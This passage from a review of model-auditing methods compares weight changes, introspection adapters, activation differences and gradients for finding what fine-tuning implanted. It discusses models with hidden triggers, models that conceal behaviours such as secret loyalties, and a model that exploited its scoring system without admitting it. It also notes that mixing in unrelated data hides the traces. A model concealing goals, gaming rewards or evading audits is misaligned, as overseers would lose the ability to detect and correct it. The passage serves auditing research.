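Weight changes may sometimes reveal part of a trigger. According to Bulut, Snigdha Chandan Khilar found one token of a trigger phrase by examining changes in the early matrices that read each token. Bulut's own summary covers only what the fine-tuned model writes, so it cannot show the trigger.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B and a much wider range of behaviours. After ordinary fine-tuning, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested it on the models from *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 language models that have concerning behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and don't admit them when asked. In the benchmark, an AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools. In the original results, the agent did best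 with tools that use only the model's replies.

The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the best earlier tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The earlier tools included Activation Oracles. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of ten guesses was right, so an auditor would still have had to work out which guess was right.

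The adapter also often makes a model report behaviours from the adapter's training set that the model doesn't have, especially when applied to the original model. The reports can miss the underlying goal, too. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit the scoring system used in its training. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never said that it was trying to get high scores.

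These methods read weight changes only indirectly, because the model must run to produce an answer. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter learns to interpret weights or activations. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a constant vector added at one layer of Qwen3 14B made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as without an adapter. The information must already have been available in the activations, and the vector helped the model describe it.

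### Activation differences on unrelated text

Activations can reveal fine-tuning more directly if we run the same text through both models and subtract. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens:

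d = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Averaging cancels changes that depend on the text and leaves the shift that all the texts share.

The researchers interpreted d in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, to see which words it resembles most. They also added a multiple of d to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered 20 unrelated prompts. When one of these prompts asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice replied with tips about high-growth stocks.

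The 33 test models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 had to identify what each model was trained on. In the table, "broad objective" means the agent's answer scored at least 2 out of 5, which usually required naming the general topic, and "details" means it scored at least 4.

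| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Broad objective found (%) | Details found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Results from activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The differences helped far more than extra questions did. They still helped when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its general chat training, even though this made the total difference much larger.

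### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues see their success as a warning. All the texts in a narrow training set share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject on every input. This constant shift acts like a steering vector that training has built into the weights.

To test this explanation, they reset the fine-tuned models' activations along d to their original values. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as expected if the shift had helped them predict it. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

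Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the trace much weaker, even with only one unrelated text for every ten of the original texts. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer rose above 2 in any setting. Mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well. General chat training left little or no detectable trace, and training on a somewhat broader domain left a partial one. The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning and may be much lower for a typical commercial model.

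The same concern applies to other audits that use implanted behaviours. *AuditBench* found that models trained on synthetic documents, like most of those in Minder and colleagues' experiments, were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Shenoy and colleagues tried to avoid giveaway traces by mixing ordinary conversations into some of their training sets.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic fine-tuned models, each made with one of 213 published adapters for Qwen3 14B or Gemma 3 12B. The paper measured how each adapter changed the model's responses to 1,523 safety test prompts, then trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. Its new design, DAIA, receives each layer's original output and the change made by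 fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table shows accuracy in percent on models and kinds of harm that were not in the training data.

| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common training answer | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the fine-tuned model's activations | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Separating the change from the original output helps, but the best result is only 8 points above always guessing the same answer, and for Gemma the gain is less than one point. On new kinds of harm in familiar models, a probe does better on average than either adapter. Unintended side effects of ordinary fine-tuning are evidently much harder to detect than a deliberately implanted topic.

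### What gradients add

An auditor who has only the two sets of weights must choose texts before computing any gradients. The dot product of a candidate text's gradient with the weight change estimates how much fine-tuning changed the loss on that text. A large fall in loss doesn't prove that the model trained on the text. In the earlier example of a single gradient step, the formula predicted a fall of 0.4 for the input (1, 0), although the network had trained only on (1, 1). We could also measure the change in loss directly by running both models. Gradients are more useful when we look for a set of texts that could together have produced the weight change.

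*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose a useful substitute for the training data from a large public collection, given only the original and fine-tuned weights. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, training on the chosen texts gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random texts and a benchmark of 88%. For a model trained on web documents, the chosen texts lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the reference model's 2.0. The collection doesn't need to contain any of the original training texts, so the chosen texts don't prove what the training data contained.

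An auditor with the real training data can ask more precise questions. Influence functions can rank the training examples by their estimated effect on a behaviour, and persona vectors can screen them for a trait without gradients. MAGIC can estimate the examples' effects much more accurately if every intermediate state of the training run is available. An auditor who has the weights from before and after a single plain gradient step can compute the batch's exact gradient by dividing the change in the weights by −η, where η is the learning rate. Attacks such as DAGER can sometimes recover the batch's text from that gradient.

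Without the data or these intermediate states, an auditor can't establish which examples taught a behaviour or what order they came in, because different training sets can lead to the same final weights. Even with the data, an audit can fail. Bulut cites an auditing agent by Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini that could read the fine-tuning data and question both models. With a 1% false alarm rate on harmless models, it flagged harmful ones in 56.2% of its audits.

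### Comparing the evidence

None of these studies gave the same auditor the weights, activations and gradients of the same fine-tuned models, and none of their comparisons included gradients. Bulut compared weights with outputs, the study of image adapters compared weights with activation probes, and Shenoy and colleagues compared their adapters with tools that use activations or replies.

For now, which kind of data to use depends mainly on what an auditor has and wants to know. Weights are well suited to screening many adapters for a known type of problem, while activation differences are better for finding the subject of the fine-tuning when it is unknown. Gradients are most useful when the auditor has candidate texts to test. The results in the table come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

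| Data | Access needed | Dependence on chosen inputs | Cost | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | adapter file, or both sets of full weights | none for simple statistics | cheap per model, but trained detectors need hundreds or thousands of labelled examples | all 300 test adapters classified correctly across three language models, with familiar triggers |
| Weights and activations, through self-description | a running model with the same base as the adapter's training models | depends on the questions asked | hundreds or thousands of fine-tuned models to train the adapter, then cheap to reuse | 59% success on *AuditBench*, with ten guesses per model |
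| Activations | running copies of both models | low for narrow fine-tuning, where unrelated text works | 10,000 short texts through both models, plus an AI agent | broad objective found for 91% of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models |
| Gradients | both sets of weights and candidate texts; the real data or intermediate states for tracing causes | high, because each gradient belongs to one text and target | a forward and backward pass per candidate text | substitute training data that gave 80% accuracy, against a benchmark of 88% |
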